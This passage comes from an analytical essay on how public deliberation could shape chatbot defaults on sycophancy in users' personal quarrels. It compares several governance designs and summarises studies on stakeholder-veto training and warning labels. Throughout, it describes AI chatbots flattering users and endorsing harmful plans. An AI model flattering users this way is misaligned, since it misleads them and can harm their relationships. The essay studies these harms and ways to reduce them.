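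The method also needs a standard for what counts as a good reason. One coder might accept a user's lived experience as grounds for a change, while another might require published research. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting scores under several standards, or matching the standard to the people who will use the model. Public participants could help set the standard by saying what should lead a chatbot to change its answer about a quarrel, which is a different question from which answer they enjoy.

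### Asking for rules and cases together

The public's preference can depend on whether organizers ask about a general rule or about particular answers. Organizers could ask the same people both questions, then show each person where their choices conflict.

Suppose 70 of 100 participants approve the rule "tell users relevant truths about their own conduct", and 60 prefer a reply to the birthday quarrel that doesn't mention the user's insult. At least 30 people (70 + 60 − 100) must have chosen both. Organizers would ask these people to change the rule, change their verdict on the reply, or write an exception.

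OpenAI's staff already write rules in a similar way. They pair principles with short examples of hard cases, and OpenAI compares the result to a constitution with case law. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". But its staff resolve the conflicts themselves, whereas this design would return them to the participants.

People's judgments about single cases are likely to conflict often with the policies they prefer, since people in experiments accepted some well-meant lies in single cases but preferred honesty as a policy. There is less evidence that people resolve such conflicts well. The map of choices helped the 15 people who tried it notice hidden decisions, but that doesn't show they would make better decisions about flattery.

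People can also make their views consistent by adding an exception so broad that the rule rarely applies. "Tell the truth unless the user is upset" would exempt most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot. Even if every participant has consistent views, the reasons a majority supports can contradict the conclusion a majority supports. Organizers would have to decide in advance whether the rule or the cases take priority when that happens.

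### Showing later effects or waiting to ask

Organizers could show participants evidence of how flattery and candor affect users later, before they vote, or ask users to rate a conversation some weeks after it ends. Both approaches account for effects that instant ratings miss. OpenAI was misled by instant ratings in April 2025.

A briefing on the *Science* experiments should explain that they compared flattery with disapproval, not with a neutral answer. It should also distinguish the findings from researchers' concerns. Myra Cheng, who led the study, worries that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations", as quoted in the Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*. Her worry is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure whether this happens.

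Whoever selects the evidence can still steer the vote, which is why Meta's forum had outsiders vet its briefing. Delayed ratings avoid that problem because they rely on people's own experience, but people may not learn much from that experience. In the three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot could hardly have attributed their slightly lower satisfaction with other people to the chatbot, because they couldn't know how the weeks would have gone with a different one.

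It would be better to ask users about their quarrel with a friend than about the chatbot. The developer could randomly give consenting users a flattering or a candid chatbot, then ask a month later whether they had made up with the friend. Comparing the two groups could reveal a harm that no individual user had noticed. The results would need careful interpretation, because making up is not always a good outcome.

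### Hearing from the people the advice affects

If only users are consulted, the friend in the birthday quarrel has no say. Organizers could recruit people who have recently been on the other side of a dispute, or have each participant judge an answer twice, once as the user and once as the friend. OpenAI has some reason to do this because, according to Newsroom America, the value of "care" in its updated Model Spec includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

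Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, have a model imagine the absent people instead. Their method, published in October 2026, has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's account, lists other people with a stake in it and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
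3. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then judges whether each of the three people, and the user, would accept or veto it.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts to replies that somebody vetoes.

In one example, a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model simulates the reactions of the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner. The authors might veto advice to put self-care first, but all three parties might accept a question about whether colleagues deserve to have their work read.

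For an accepted reply *w* and a vetoed reply *l*, training minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]) − (α/|*w*|) log π(*w*).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, |*w*| is the accepted reply's length, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part falls as the model favors the accepted reply over the vetoed one more strongly than it did before training. The second part falls as the accepted reply becomes more likely. β controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior, and α sets the weight of the second part.

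Using vetoes instead of votes protects someone who has several opponents, such as the sibling whom three others outvoted in an earlier example.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained four small models and reported these main results:

| Test | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who state a harmful plan | Never endorse it | 34.4% endorsed | 3.4% endorsed |
| Reddit users judged to be in the wrong | Never clear them | 75.0% cleared | 34.1% cleared |
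| The same conflict told by each side | Never clear both people | 62.9% cleared both | 26.6% cleared both |
| General advice | Endorse users as often as people do | 17.8 points off | 8.0 points off |

These are large improvements, although AI models judged the answers and nobody used the trained models to settle a real quarrel. The figures for harmful plans and general advice count only replies that clearly endorsed or criticized the user. On general advice, the main model tested did so in 28.2% of replies. It also became more likely to blame Reddit users who had done nothing wrong. Some models began to answer as if they were the injured party, complaining of hurt feelings, until an extra round of training corrected this.

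The study also suggests that a developer that responds to complaints about flattery by making its chatbot neutral could end up with much the same problem. The researchers trained one model to avoid taking sides and gave it a message from a user who had cheated on a girlfriend. The model told the user that their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

An imagined friend is a weak substitute for a real one because the model may rely on stereotypes, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. A veto can also protect the wrong person. If a user wants to leave a controlling partner, the imagined partner might veto every supportive reply while the user vetoes every critical one. That would leave no acceptable reply, so the case would provide no information. Recruiting real people from both sides would give better information, but somebody would still have to decide whose objections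 deserve weight.

### Requiring agreement across groups

The process could require each rule to have support from groups that usually disagree, as Anthropic did when it turned votes on Polis into principles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar standard that Stray and colleagues proposed in 2026 for contested political questions. It defines a good answer as one that wins as much approval as possible across groups with opposing views, and a large study with human participants supported that definition.

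Scoring a proposal by multiplying each group's approval rate works well for politics, where an answer that flatters one side usually annoys the other. But it can't stop a rule that every group likes. If 90% of conservatives and 90% of liberals wanted a chatbot that takes the user's side, the proposal would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, above Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723.

Organizers could instead group people by their position in a quarrel, since users and the people they quarrel with want different things. But most people have been in both positions, so participants would have to take on one of these roles for each case.

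The organizers also need to decide what happens if no proposal passes. The easiest choice is to keep the existing default, but ordinary chatbots already tend to argue for the user's view. A high threshold for passing proposals could therefore make the model's existing flattery harder to remove.

### Letting users choose, with a warning

A developer could let users choose between an encouraging, a balanced and a blunt style, and explain what each does. Users who want encouragement could then have it without imposing it on anyone else. This approach relies on the assumption that people who know a chatbot flatters them can discount its praise.

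Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation with one of three messages: a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with an added statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

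Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood and validated as they did without a label, which may be why the flattery still influenced them.

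The results don't rule out a small benefit from warnings. The researchers had planned to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They could do that for the most severe warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship, but not for either flattery warning's effect on people's belief that they were right. The experiment also gave everyone a flattering chatbot, so it doesn't show how people respond to one they have knowingly chosen.

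A developer should not rely on a label to make a flattering default safe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the answers instead, for example by including other people's perspectives or asking questions that help users think through a situation.

A chatbot can also drift from what a user asked for by relying on inferred preferences. The updated Model Spec has a section on how the model should use past conversations and memories to infer what people want. A chatbot might infer from one bad evening that a user always wants encouragement. Requiring an explicit instruction, as OpenAI has done for truthfulness, guards against this.

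### Publishing reasons and a review date

When a developer departs from the public's choice, it could publish the poll result, its reasons and a date for reconsidering. This would make it harder for a company to pick whichever argument suits its business and never revisit the decision. The developer should also explain what would change its mind. For example, a developer that refused to make its chatbot take users' sides could promise to repeat the poll in a year, and to accept the result if its own trials had found no effect on users' willingness to apologize.

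OpenAI already publishes versions of its Model Spec, and it argues that published rules constrain a company because the company has to make any change explicit. But OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company will not write a blog post about every update, so readers may find that a rule on flattery has changed without learning why.

The April 2025 episode modestly supports publishing reasons, because outsiders can now hold OpenAI to its promise to test for sycophancy before launch. However, publishing a reason doesn't give anyone the power to reject it if it is bad. Georgetown Law thinks companies are unlikely to adopt strong measures against sycophancy on their own, because these may conflict with how they make money. An outside auditor or regulator could at least check that the review happens and that the company applies the test it announced.

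### One vote under each design

Suppose that, after a weekend of discussion, 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 people want the chatbot to take users' side in personal conflicts unless the users ask for something else. Half the sample has asked a chatbot about a quarrel, and 70% of that half supports the proposal, compared with 50% of the other half. Asked a separate question, 80% of the whole sample agree that a chatbot should tell users relevant truths about their conduct.

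| Design | Decision on the 60% vote |
|---|---|
| Honesty minimum | Adopt a more supportive tone, but don't tell users they were right unless the facts support it |
| Rules and cases together | Return the conflict to the participants before deciding |
| Later effects | Adopt the proposal if the discussion covered the effects of flattery, then measure what happens to users' relationships |
| People affected | Reject any default that blames someone the chatbot hasn't heard from |
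| Agreement across groups | Reject the proposal and keep the existing default |
| User choice with a warning | Adopt the proposal, label it and let the other 40% switch it off |
| Published reasons | Accept or reject the proposal, but explain a rejection and set a review date |

Asking participants to resolve the conflict between their answers could reverse the result. At least 60 + 80 − 100 = 40% of the sample, or 400 people, supported both side-taking and telling users the truth. If just over a quarter of them stopped supporting side-taking and nobody else changed their mind, side-taking would lose its majority.

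The proposal clearly fails the requirement for agreement across groups, because 0.70 × 0.50 is 0.35. But users might notice little difference if the existing chatbot already favors their side, because rejecting the proposal would leave them with a milder version of what the majority wanted.

The sharpest conflict is between user choice and hearing from the people affected. User choice is meant to protect the 40% who disagree, by letting them turn the flattery off. That doesn't help the friend, who may not use the chatbot at all.

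A better-written default might avoid some of these conflicts. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that a model act as a caring adviser rather than a decision-maker, ask questions when it lacks context, and help users notice options they have missed. Anthropic says Claude should not give overconfident verdicts based on one side of a story. In the birthday quarrel, the chatbot could sympathize with the user's exhaustion, say that it has heard only their account, and ask what the friend had prepared before the cancellation.

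That reply would satisfy the honesty minimum and take the friend into account. It might also satisfy many of the 60%, if they wanted kindness. Organizers could find out by adding it to the ballot alongside side-taking and blunt criticism. If most people still chose side-taking, it would become the default under user choice, while the honesty minimum would forbid it whenever the facts did not support the user.
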